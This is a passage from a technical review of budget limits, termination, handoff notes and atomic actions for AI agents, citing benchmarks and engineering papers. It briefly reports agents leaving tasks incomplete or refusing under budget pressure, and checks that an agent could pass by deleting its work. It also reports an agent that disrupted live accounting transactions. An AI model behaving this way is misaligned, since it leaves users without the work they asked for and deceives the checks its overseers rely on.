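when R lies inside the range, with a minimum of zero, and nothing when R lies outside. With 60,000 tokens to go, "50,000 to 80,000" scores 0.5 and "20,000 to 50,000" scores 0. Answering "impossible" on a run that succeeded also scores 0.

### Optimism about the remaining cost

The best agents were not reliably the best estimators, as the SWE-bench results show.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failure detection (F₁) | Ranges containing the true cost |
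| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 48.8% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 23.4% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 52.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 21.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 32.8% | 6.5% |

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and budget awareness across all twenty pairings of model and environment. They give this figure for the ranges in one passage and for the feasibility score in another. The five Warehouse pairings also have no success rate, so they can't be included in such a correlation. For the other fifteen, the published results give a correlation of roughly 0.45 with either measure. Much of this correlation is due to Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate throughout and mostly the worst ranges. Without that model, success and accurate ranges are practically uncorrelated.

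The direction of the errors was more consistent. In all twenty pairings, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, and within an environment, weaker models were more optimistic. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and these predictions dropped sharply only in the last fifth.

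By then an agent has little room to act. Suppose the supplier agent has a budget of 160,000 tokens and its history again grows by 2,000 tokens per step. It passes four-fifths of its budget during step 11, bringing its total to 132,000. The next call reads 24,000 tokens and leaves 4,000. If the agent uses that call to open another page, it will have too few tokens left for another call to write a handoff note.

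Optimism makes it harder for an agent to terminate gracefully, though Lin and colleagues didn't test what agents write at a limit. An agent that expects to finish has no reason to save a draft or list the suppliers it hasn't checked, so when it reaches the limit, the prices it has found are still scattered through its history. Something other than the agent's own forecast has to trigger the instruction to prepare a partial result. The video agent, for example, gets warnings at fixed percentages of its cap.

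A simple calculation can replace part of the forecast. On Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a rule that multiplies the average amount used per turn so far by the number of turns left. The models usually did better on storage space, especially early on, but the rule often did as well on money. The rule would underestimate token use for an agent that rereads its history. If each of the supplier agent's ten steps adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the agent has read 30,000 tokens after five steps. The rule predicts another 30,000, but the agent will read another 80,000. Software that counts tokens has to include the growth of the history, or its estimates will be as optimistic as the models'.

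### What training improved

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on Sokoban. Half of the checkpoints were feasible and half were not, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Before training, the model judged feasibility correctly at 25.5% of checkpoints. After fine-tuning on examples with the right answers, it reached about 90%.

Estimating usage was harder. The share of estimated ranges that contained the actual usage rose from 10.5% to 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The 47% figure applies to one model, one puzzle (Sokoban) and ranges of moderate width, though Lin and colleagues describe it as a cap. The same model reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% on Warehouse after training on those tasks. On Sokoban, training the model to give ranges of 1,000 tokens either side raised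 the share to 90–97%, but such a range covers most of a 2,500-token budget, so it's of little use for planning.

Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning step failed. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which is right at half the checkpoints but would stop every run immediately. Models that Lin and colleagues trained on one task and moved to another also earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task, so an operator would probably need training examples from their own tasks.

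### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Even a late alarm can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run when the model first output "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Suppose an operator starts 100 runs and 30 of them fail after using 160,000 tokens each. The failed runs use 4.8 million tokens, so a policy that saves 40% of them frees 1.92 million. If it also loses three successes, it pays only if a success is worth less than

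1,920,000 / 3 = 640,000 tokens.

At Opus 5.5's uncached input price, that is $2.56. A buyer for whom a correct recommendation is worth $300 would save $7.68 on tokens and lose $900. Early stopping therefore suits work where a single success is worth little, such as making many attempts at the same problem when one good result is enough.

The break-even value also depends on how many runs fail. If only 10 of the 100 fail and the error rates stay the same, the policy saves 640,000 tokens and loses nearly four successes. It is then worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 166,000 tokens.

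These figures don't include the tokens used to ask the model whether it will finish. If the 70 successful runs use 80,000 tokens each, the 100 runs use about 8.5 million tokens even with early stopping. If the operator asked a separate question after every step, the model would have to reread the same history and would use nearly another 8.5 million tokens, far more than the 1.92 million saved. The operator would have to ask rarely or have the model include an estimate in its ordinary responses.

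The averages also hide large differences between the environments.

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | Checkpoints judged, all models | False alarms, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 1,677 | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 2,843 | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 2,560 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 6,399 | 545 |

Nearly all the false alarms came from Warehouse. GPT-5.2 raised 176 of them there, across 64 runs that would have met their targets, each with ten checkpoints. Even if these alarms were concentrated in as few runs as possible, the policy would have stopped 18 of the 64. The success rate on Warehouse would have fallen from 50% to 36% at best, a loss of at least 14 points, compared with 4.2 points overall.

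The policy appears to have almost no downside on SWE-bench, the environment closest to everyday agent work. However, Lin and colleagues sampled at most 512 checkpoints per model there. Software that checked at every turn might end failing runs sooner, but it would also have more chances to raise a false alarm.

An operator can avoid most of the risk by treating "impossible" as a signal to write a handoff note or ask a person, while letting the run continue. A false alarm then adds one model call, and the agent can still finish the task.

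### Agents that wrap up too soon

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a model that took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to judge that its context window was nearly full, even though it often had plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise.

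Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety". It concerns the context window, not total spending, but the effect on a task can be similar. Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to stop the model from wrapping up early. It also switched on a window of one million tokens but used only 200,000, after which the model behaved normally. The company gives no figures for how often the problem occurred.

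Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured something similar with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. They gave six models puzzles with up to 12 disks, whose solutions all fit within the models' output limits. Other models then checked the written reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete.

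Giving up in this way accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such statements. Correct answers were also 54% longer.

Models overestimated their token use by about 24% when they expressed this worry about length and underestimated it by 19% when they didn't. This fits with BAGEN's results, since an agent that underestimates its token use will tend to continue and one that overestimates it may give up. But Igbinedion and colleagues asked for the estimates after each answer, so their results can't show that a high estimate caused a model to stop. The puzzles also involved no tools and no visible budget.

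The behaviour can change from one model version to the next. Anthropic found it so strong in Sonnet 4.5 that its engineers periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handoff note. The behaviour was gone in Opus 4.5, so they could drop these resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". A developer who keeps such a workaround after changing models may be running handoffs that no longer help.

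### Showing the agent its budget

As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature that shows several Claude models a countdown of their remaining tokens. The countdown warns the model about its budget but does not impose a hard limit. Anthropic intends it to help the model finish with a summary or progress report, but warns that a budget clearly too small for the task can make the model refuse, do much less than the user asked or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers to measure normal token use first and begin with a budget that would cover 99% of tasks. The document gives no measurements of how the countdown affects quality or completion.

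The countdown also counts new text only once and ignores rereading, so it doesn't measure cost. Over ten steps of 2,000 tokens each, it would fall by 20,000 tokens while the model read 110,000. If a developer's software resends the full history and also lowers the remaining figure at each request, the countdown falls too fast and the model stops early with budget left.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, measured the effect of showing web search agents their used and remaining calls after every tool result. They compared these agents with ordinary agents, and both had limits on searches and page visits. With 100 calls allowed for each tool, showing the counts raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6% for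 Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The ordinary agents often stopped with most of their budget unused. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 14 of its 100 searches on average, stopping because it had found an answer it treated as sufficient or had got stuck. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the display raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%. That is about what the ordinary agent reached with 100 calls per tool, and it cost 31% less.

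These agents didn't rush when they could see the budget. One likely reason is that the budget was large for the task, so seeing it encouraged them to continue. Anthropic's warning concerns budgets that are plainly too small. The prompt also told the agents to make the best use of their resources and advised them on how to use tools at different budget levels, so the experiment measured the combined effect of showing the budget and giving this advice.

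### Newer models

The most recent evidence also concerns the context window. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on questions about US federal finances. The models could replace parts of their history with summaries and received a warning when the window was nearly full.

With a window of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer at the first warning, while the other three models mostly summarized their history and continued. At small window sizes, Opus scored lower than when the software summarized its history automatically. The early answers may have caused this, but the study doesn't isolate their effect.

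When the models chose to summarize depended heavily on the prompt. Devoto and colleagues normally told them to consider summarizing only once the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary at 29% of a 128,000-token window instead of 84%, and Opus made its first at 16%. Kimi and DeepSeek also scored about 8 points below the automatic method without the instruction when windows were 128,000 tokens or more. The test had only 90 questions, so small differences between the models mean little.

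No one appears to have published a rerun of BAGEN on models of this generation, so it is unknown whether they still underestimate how much budget they need to finish, or whether they detect a failing run before the last fifth of the budget.

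## A limit that holds and a reserved last turn

Models often misjudge how much more budget they will need, so the software has to enforce the limit and reserve part of the budget for a final message. An agent can still exceed a hard limit if the software checks spending only after each call, because the call that crosses the limit has already run by then.

### How far a run can overshoot

If the software checks the token count before every call, a single agent can overshoot its limit by at most one call, and agents working in parallel can overshoot by one call each. Suppose eight workers share a limit of one million tokens and each call can use 50,000. If all eight start a call when the count is just below the limit, the run can end up to 400,000 tokens over it.

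Ye and Tan call a budget warning soft enforcement and a hard limit hard enforcement. A warning doesn't guarantee that the model will stop, but hard enforcement can also act late. In one of their tests, an agent with a 40,000-token budget had used 56,000 tokens by the time the software halted it.

In another of their tests, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second reviewed it. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, the pair used 90% fewer tokens on average than with six rounds and no token limit. They solved 37 problems instead of 42, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The limited pair's prompt also showed its remaining budget, so the test can't show which measure saved the tokens.

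### Charging a call before it starts

Khan avoids the late check by charging each call in advance. The software estimates the most a call could cost, using the input size plus a safety margin and the longest response allowed. It subtracts that amount from the budget, or refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. After the response arrives, the software returns the unused amount to the budget.

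Suppose the supplier agent has 80,000 tokens left, and its next call will send about 50,000 and may return up to 4,000. With a 20% margin on the input, the software reserves 64,000. If the call uses 52,000, the software releases the unused 12,000, leaving the agent with 28,000. The next call would need a reservation of more than 60,000, so the software refuses it and the agent stays within its limit.

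Khan's proof that spending stays under the limit depends on five assumptions:

- The estimate of the input is never lower than what the provider bills.
- The provider respects the cap on the length of the response.
- The provider reports usage truthfully.
- Prices don't change during the run.
- The budget is small enough for the computer to store without a numerical overflow.

The first assumption needs testing for each provider. With Anthropic's models, Khan's basic estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 when the tool descriptions were deeply nested, so he doubles it. The second assumption fails for some reasoning models, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the cap doesn't cover, so Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee. Whether hidden reasoning counts towards the cap depends on the provider. It did in the office-task benchmark by Xu and colleagues.

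High estimates also leave money unspent. Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents. The software allowed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Tasks cost less than 0.2 cents on average, so the remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for about five more. But the software reserved a little over one cent per task, 5.64 times the actual cost, which was more than the budget had left. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

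For a single agent, the method needs very little code. In Khan's tests, a four-line counter using the same estimates enforced the limit as well as his full software library did.

### Splitting a budget among subagents

When an agent delegates work, its subagents' allowances must not add up to more than its own budget. Ye and Tan suggest equal shares, shares in proportion to estimated difficulty, or shares that the subagents request and a coordinator caps. They hold back 10–15% for coordination and surprises. With 100,000 tokens and 10% held back, three subagents with equal shares get 30,000 each. Unused tokens return to a common pool.

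Ye and Tan report that their software never broke this rule in 50 trials. But the rule covers only the allowances, not the tokens agents use, and the same trials included the agent that used 56,000 tokens on an allowance of 40,000.

The software also has to subtract a subagent's allowance from the parent's budget, or both can use the same tokens. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that does this. An early version accepted negative allowances, so giving a subagent −10,000 tokens would have raised the parent's budget by 10,000. Sikaroudi fixed the error in the next version. Concordat also caps each response at the number of tokens left, but this can't limit the input. If input counts towards the budget, an agent with 5,000 tokens left and a 60,000-token history will exceed its budget on its next call.

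Khan compared several ways of sharing a budget, using a race between subagents that recurs in his incident catalogue. Three subagents each made one call that cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). The software estimated 31 units per call.

| How the subagents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common balance, no reservation | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Common balance, one reservation at a time | 60 | 1 | 23 |
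| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without reservations, the subagents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. Giving each subagent an equal share of 20 units prevented this, but no work got done because each call was estimated to need 31 units. If the software had let the other subagents wait instead of refusing them at once, 37 units would have been left after the first call, enough to reserve a second.

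Agents that share a budget also need a single record of what they have spent. Microsoft found that two agents in TokenOps, its system for controlling agent spending, each kept their own count against the same $2 limit, so together they could spend $4. Microsoft moved the count to a shared ledger, and TokenOps now blocks a call if its worst-case cost exceeds the remaining balance. By default, however, TokenOps reads a local copy of the ledger and updates the shared one after each call. Agents running at the same time can still act on an outdated balance, so a strict limit requires the slower setting, which reads the shared ledger every time.

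Agents can overspend a correctly split budget when one agent's allowance is refunded and given to another. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that may make two paid calls and gives one each to workers A and B. B makes its call. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes A has failed, takes back its allowance and gives it to B, which makes another call. Then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget for two, although every transfer looked correct at the time.

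Zhu and Wang propose counting a call with an unknown outcome against the budget until there is proof that it did or didn't take effect. If no proof arrives, the software writes the money off. The budget can shrink because of calls that never happened, but the agents can't spend the same money twice. Zhu and Wang tested the method with formal models and simulated crashes, not in a working agent product.

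### A worker, a check and a budget

Enforcing a limit doesn't show whether the work is finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) combines a limit with a test of the result. A worker attempts the task, an independent check determines whether the result passes, and the operator declares the budget before the run.

For the supplier search, the check could be a short program that opens the finished comparison and looks for ten rows, each with a price and the URL of its source page. The run ends when the check passes. If the check fails, the agent tries again, and the run halts after three failed attempts. The agent can't end the task by claiming to have finished, because the check reads only the comparison and the agent has no permission to change the check.

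Sometimes the check can't produce a result. Suppose it compares the rows in the agent's file with a list of the ten suppliers and can't read one of the two files. If the agent's file is damaged, the check should reject it so that the agent can try again. If the list is damaged, another attempt can't help, and the run should stop with an error. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish these cases by who owns the file, which is known because the operator has already declared which files the agent may not change.

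The software also stops a run early if several attempts in a row change nothing. In one test, the limit was ten attempts, and the software was set to stop after three in a row without progress. A worker that achieved nothing stopped after three attempts, and one that made progress in its first four stopped after seven. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per attempt, so stopping after three attempts instead of ten would save nearly six minutes. The workers in this test were simple scripts, so it confirms that the software counts unproductive attempts correctly but doesn't show how often real agents stall.

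### Why repairs need one shared counter

Larger tasks have several steps, each with its own check. Suppose one agent collects the prices, another calculates the delivered cost and a third drafts a recommendation. The third step may fail because a price from the first is in the wrong currency. The third agent can't fix this itself, so the software has to send the work back to the first step, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call a repair.

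A repair has to give the repeated steps new attempts, or they couldn't execute. But this refills the counters that were supposed to guarantee that the run ends. A single repair counter for the whole run, which nothing refills, restores that guarantee. Each attempt uses up some of the current round, and each repair starts a new round but leaves one repair fewer.

If R is the number of repairs allowed and mᵥ is the number of attempts allowed for step v, the total number of attempts is at most

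(R + 1) · Σ mᵥ.

With two repairs and three steps of three attempts each, the limit is (2 + 1) · (3 + 3 + 3) = 27 attempts. Without repairs it would be 9. An operator can calculate this before starting the run. The actual number is often lower, because a repair repeats only the chosen step and the steps that depend on it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each step has its own repair counter, two steps could repair each other forever. This is true only if a repair also refills the counters, because otherwise they would eventually run out. In the example, a failed recommendation repeats all three steps, including the recommendation itself, so that step's counter would refill every time. Even so, a single counter is easier to get right than separate ones.

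The counter also has to survive a crash. The software reads the number of past repairs from a permanent log, because a count held in memory would reset whenever the program restarted. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard in a test, the run never ended.

The formula counts attempts, and an attempt can include many model calls. If each attempt may use 50,000 tokens, 27 attempts can use 1.35 million. The proof also assumes that every attempt and every check eventually ends, so each needs its own limit. Even with those limits, a run can end without achieving anything. One of the paper's own loops used up all its attempts on every run because the agent program was returning empty output.

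### Runs that start over forever

If a run reaches its limit and returns only an error, the next run starts from the beginning. That may work if the first run used more of the budget than usual. But if the task always needs more than the budget allows, every run will stop before finishing. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a strict limit is counterproductive in that case.

Suppose the buyer has 35 suppliers to compare, each page adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and each run is limited to 500,000 tokens. The agent can read 21 pages, because the 22nd would bring the total to 506,000. Ten runs from scratch could use more than 4.6 million tokens without reaching the 22nd supplier. If a program restarts the agent automatically, the restarts form a runaway loop even though each run stays within its limit, so the operator also has to limit the number of restarts.

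A handoff note solves the problem by letting a second run continue the work without carrying the first 20 pages in its history. If the first run stops after those pages and writes a 2,000-token note, it uses 464,000 tokens in total. The second run reads the note and checks the other 15 suppliers, using about 270,000. Together they use about 734,000 tokens, compared with 1.26 million for one uninterrupted run. The saving depends on the note containing everything the second run needs from the first 20 pages.

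### Taking the reserve out of the limit

The obvious way to get a handoff note is to grant the agent one more turn after it reaches the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues reject this because the real limit would then be the declared one plus the unknown cost of a summary. Their software takes the reserve out of the limit instead. If the total is W and the reserve is r, ordinary work gets W − r and the final turn gets r:

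(W − r) + r = W.

The final note therefore can't push the worker past its limit. The software reserves time for the note. If a run has 960 seconds and a reserve of 60, the software interrupts ordinary work at 900 seconds and gives the agent the last 60 for the note. The reserve must be less than half the total. If the final turn hangs or produces nothing, the run ends in the same state as it would have without a note. An operator who presses the kill switch gets no final turn, because the switch is meant to stop everything at once.

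The limit doesn't cover the check, because a check that is cut off gives no verdict. In the released version, the check may take as long as the declared limit, so a run with a one-hour limit could last two hours. An operator who needs a shorter total time has to set a shorter limit for the check.

The same method works for tokens. Suppose the limit is 500,000 tokens, the final call may have to read a context of 60,000, and the note may be 2,000 long. The reserve is then

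60,000 + 2,000 = 62,000,

so ordinary work has to stop at 438,000.

After 20 pages, the supplier agent has used 420,000 tokens. Another page would bring the total to 462,000, past the point where ordinary work must stop, so the software blocks it. The final call reads 42,000 tokens and writes 2,000, bringing the total to 464,000. Without a reserve, the agent would open the 21st page and have 38,000 tokens left. That is too few to reread its 44,000-token history and write a note, so the buyer would lose the results from the first 20 pages.

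This works only if the software checks each call before it starts. If it checked afterwards, an agent at 437,000 tokens could make another 60,000-token call and have only 3,000 left for the note. The reserve also has to be large enough for the longest history the agent may build up, since the final call rereads all of it. If the limit is in dollars, the operator should calculate the reserve at the full input price, because the cache may have expired. At Opus 5.5's prices, reading 60,000 tokens costs 24 cents without a cache and 1.2 cents with one.

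### Notes written during the run

An agent can avoid most of this cost by writing notes as it works. After reading each page, it could add a line to a file listing the supplier, the price and the page's address. If the software stops the run, the file already exists and nobody has to pay for a final call.

Suppose each line has 100 tokens and stays in the agent's history. Over 20 pages, the agent writes 2,000 tokens of notes and rereading them adds 19,000, so the notes use 21,000 tokens, about half the 44,000 for the final call. If the software extracts the price from the tool's result and writes the line itself, the notes use no tokens. They also survive a crash or a kill switch, when the agent gets no final turn.

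But notes made during the run can miss the overall picture. The agent may record ten failed requests for a login page without stating that the buyer needs to supply a password. A good compromise is to keep the facts in a file during the run and reserve a small budget for a final call that reads only that file. If the notes take 2,000 tokens, the instructions 1,000, and the summary 1,000, the call needs a reserve of 4,000 tokens instead of 62,000.

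Bhardwaj and colleagues' software logs every attempt with its verdict and the budget used. When a limit ends a run, the log entry also includes the name of the file containing the handoff note, so the operator can find it.

### What a handoff note must contain

A handoff note has to let someone continue the work without repeating it or mistaking it for finished. For the original search among ten suppliers, it could look like this:

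| What the note must contain | In the supplier search | Best source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status and reason for stopping | Unfinished, token limit reached | Software |
| The original task and what counts as finished | Find the cheapest of ten suppliers, with a source for each price | Software |
| Results so far, with evidence | Seven prices, each with its page and the time of reading | Software or agent |
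| What is missing | Supplier 8 blocked, suppliers 9 and 10 not yet opened | Agent |
| What failed | Eight requests to supplier 8, all answered with a login page | Software |
| Changes made, and actions with an unknown outcome | A request for a quote sent to supplier 3, no confirmation yet | Software |
| Anything still running or costing money | Nothing | Software |
| Where to resume | Open supplier 9, and ask the buyer for a login to supplier 8 | Agent |

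The software should fill in whatever parts of the note it can copy from its own records, because the agent may forget an action or describe it wrongly. The agent is more useful for judgements, such as why an approach failed and what to try next. The next run should treat these judgements as suggestions, since a wrong diagnosis could otherwise mislead every later run.

The list of failures is easy to leave out because it contains no results. Without it, the next agent would probably try supplier 8's page again.

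### Limits that nothing enforced

Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in their own work where they had declared a bound but nothing enforced it. The clearest was the time limit on all 69 tasks in their catalogue. The software displayed the limit before each run but checked the clock only between attempts, so one task with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting ended it.

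This had concealed a second mistake. In 65 of the 69 tasks, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The scripted worker in the tests needed less than half a second, so nothing looked wrong. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per attempt, so most of their runs would have ended during the first or second attempt if the software had enforced the limits. The limit is now 90 seconds per attempt plus the reserve.

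Another fault disabled the rule for stopping an agent that makes no progress. The software compared the files after each attempt with the files at the start of the run, so one early change made every later attempt look productive.

An operator can find such faults by setting a limit far too low and checking that the run stops. In the paper's test, with the corrected time limit set to two seconds but switched off, the run lasted 60.1 seconds. The paper recommends asking, for every limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

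These results come from the software's developers, who wrote most of the tests, chose the tasks and didn't compare the software with any other agent framework. The formulas hold for any system that meets their assumptions, but the study can't show that this software stops runs more reliably than others do. The faults the developers reported in it are more convincing, since they had no reason to exaggerate them.

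### Checks that pass missing work

The independent check can fail too. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their catalogue that could pass bad or missing work, even though all of them had already been reviewed. One checked that a financial ledger balanced, but an empty ledger also balances. In the supplier search, a check that every listed price has a source would likewise pass an empty list, so an agent under budget pressure could pass it by deleting its work.

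The repaired checks rejected all 209 deliberately ruined results, but those results contained only the kinds of damage that had been used to repair the checks. When a new kind of damage removed a file's content but kept its structure, the checks accepted 14 of 60 files, or 23%. One check passed a data-protection agreement that had all the required headings but no text beneath them.

A larger budget makes a weak check more dangerous. If a check wrongly accepts bad work with probability α each time, and the agent submits bad work on all m attempts, the probability that one of them gets through is

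1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

With α = 5%, this is 5% for one attempt, 14% for three and 37% for nine. Nine is the most attempts that one step can make in the example with two repairs. The calculation assumes a constant error rate, but the rate could rise if the agent learns from each rejection what the check looks for. An operator who doubts a check may therefore get more reliable results by allowing fewer attempts and accepting a handoff note sooner.

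## Interrupted actions and the example of Ethereum gas

A buyer who receives seven prices out of ten can ignore the list if it's too incomplete to use, but a company whose agent has made some of its payments can't ignore them, because the money has already left the account. *Timeout-Aware Agent Design*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes a typical case in which an agent opens tickets in two systems, updates a shared spreadsheet and times out before it can announce the change to the team. The post recommends partial results for tasks that only read data, and complete-or-nothing execution for tasks that change something.

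Database engineers call this second property atomicity, which means that a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all. The post includes no measurements, but Ethereum, a network that processes payments and runs programs, has applied the same principle to budget limits on a large scale.

### A transaction that runs out of gas

Ethereum's computers keep a shared record of balances and run programs that change it. Anyone can submit a transaction that starts such a program, so an endless loop could tie up the whole network. According to *Gas and fees*, part of Ethereum's documentation, every operation therefore uses gas, a unit of computing effort, and every transaction has a gas limit. Putting a number on the program's working stack uses 3 gas, while writing one to a new slot in permanent storage uses 22,100.

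Suppose Alice sends 100 tokens to Bob, who has never held any, so his balance needs a new storage slot. The transaction needs 60,000 gas, but Alice has set a limit of 50,000.

| Step | Gas | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base charge for any transaction | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Checking and reducing Alice's balance | 16,900 | 37,900 |
| Writing Bob's balance to a new slot | 22,100 | 60,000 |

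After the second step, 12,100 gas is left, too little for the third. If the program stopped there, Alice would have lost 100 tokens that Bob never received. Ethereum instead reverts the change to Alice's balance and charges her for all 50,000 gas, including the 12,100 left over. At the documentation's example price of 12 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency), the failed attempt costs her 0.0006 ether.

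If Alice tries again with a limit of 70,000, the transaction uses 60,000 and she gets the other 10,000 back. In total she has paid for 110,000 gas, 83% more than if she had set a high enough limit the first time. If she tries again with 50,000, she will probably pay for another failure. If a transaction's limit is below the base charge of 21,000, Ethereum rejects it before the program starts and charges nothing.

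This design meets three of the four conditions for a sound fail-safe: spending stays under the limit, the failure is visible, and the balances are consistent. But Alice gets nothing usable, because Ethereum discards the partial result to keep the record consistent. According to ethos.dev's *Ethereum Gas, Fuel & Fees*, even the log entries that the program wrote disappear, so it can't leave a handoff note.

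### Why agents can't simply copy this

Ethereum can revert a transaction because its own computers hold every balance the transaction changes. An agent's actions usually affect systems that belong to other people. A refund goes through a payment company, and an email is delivered to the recipient's server. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint resets its conversation but doesn't recall the email, and a deleted file can be recovered only if someone has kept a copy.

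Some agent work does fit inside a single transaction. If an agent makes ten corrections to one database, the software can group them so that the database discards them all if the run stops early. This could have protected the ledger of an accounting agent like the one that disrupted live business transactions, but it could not have undone payments or messages already sent.

### Two hundred refunds

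Suppose an agent has to refund $30 to each of 200 customers. It makes one refund per call and has a limit of 120 calls, so the software stops it with $3,600 paid out and 80 customers still waiting.

A final report that reads "120 of 200 customers refunded" is truthful but of little use, because the operator still has to find out from the payment company which 120 were refunded. Without a list of those customers, the operator may be tempted to run the task again from the start.

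| What happens next | Refunded once | Refunded twice | Not refunded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Blind rerun with the same limit | 0 | 120 | 80 |
| Blind rerun with a limit of 200 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| Rerun with idempotency keys and a limit of 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing the refunds | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The blind rerun with the same limit does the most damage. It pays the first 120 customers again and stops before it reaches anyone new, so the company loses another $3,600.

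Some payment services prevent this on their own. For *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built simulated services to test agents. Refunds in these services are naturally idempotent, which means that repeating one has no further effect. A service can achieve this by refusing to refund the same purchase twice. The double payments in the table would occur if the agent sent each refund as a new transfer.

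An idempotency key, which is a label that the agent's software attaches to a request, gives other actions the same protection. If the service receives a key such as "refund-order-1047" again, it returns the original result without issuing a second refund. A rerun must therefore use the same key as the original request. Each refund also needs its own key. If the software derives the key only from the customer and the amount, a customer who is owed two refunds of $30 gets only one.

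Keys make a rerun safe, but they don't ensure progress. With a limit of 120 calls, a rerun from the top of the list would use all its calls on customers who already have their money. The agent also needs the list of completed refunds from the first run's handoff note so it can start with customer 121.

The last option in the table is to undo the work. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. It divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ that reverses its effect. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs

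Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

For the refunds, this means charging 120 customers again, starting with the most recent refund. The company may not have permission to charge them, and some will already have spent the money. Reversing 120 refunds also takes more calls than making the remaining 80. Undoing the refunds makes sense only if they were a mistake, for example because the agent had the wrong list.

Compensation also needs a budget of its own. If each step costs a and its reversal costs b, an agent with a limit of L can take at most

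L/(a + b)

steps before it has to stop and keep the rest for undoing them. With one call for each, an agent with 120 calls could make only 60 refunds. The reserve that Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside for a final note has a fixed size, but a reserve for undoing the work has to grow with every action.

### When nobody knows whether an action happened

In the example, the software stops the agent between two refunds. If it instead stopped the agent during refund 121, the payment might or might not have gone through. A lost network connection creates the same uncertainty, and researchers have tested how agents handle it.

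*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks, once normally and once with a fault. It measured how often agents recovered from the fault on tasks they had completed without it. The table shows recovery rates for two current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four multi-step tasks.

| Response to the fault | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
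| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry blindly | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key on each call | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A fault before the change is the easiest to handle, because there is nothing to repair or repeat by mistake. When the fault comes partway through the change, keys don't help, because each key protects one call and the problem is a half-finished operation. Checking first rescued only one of the four tasks, a software deployment in which the agent could see that the new version was running and send users to it. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked every retry. The agents therefore needed to be able to see the damage and have a permitted way to repair it.

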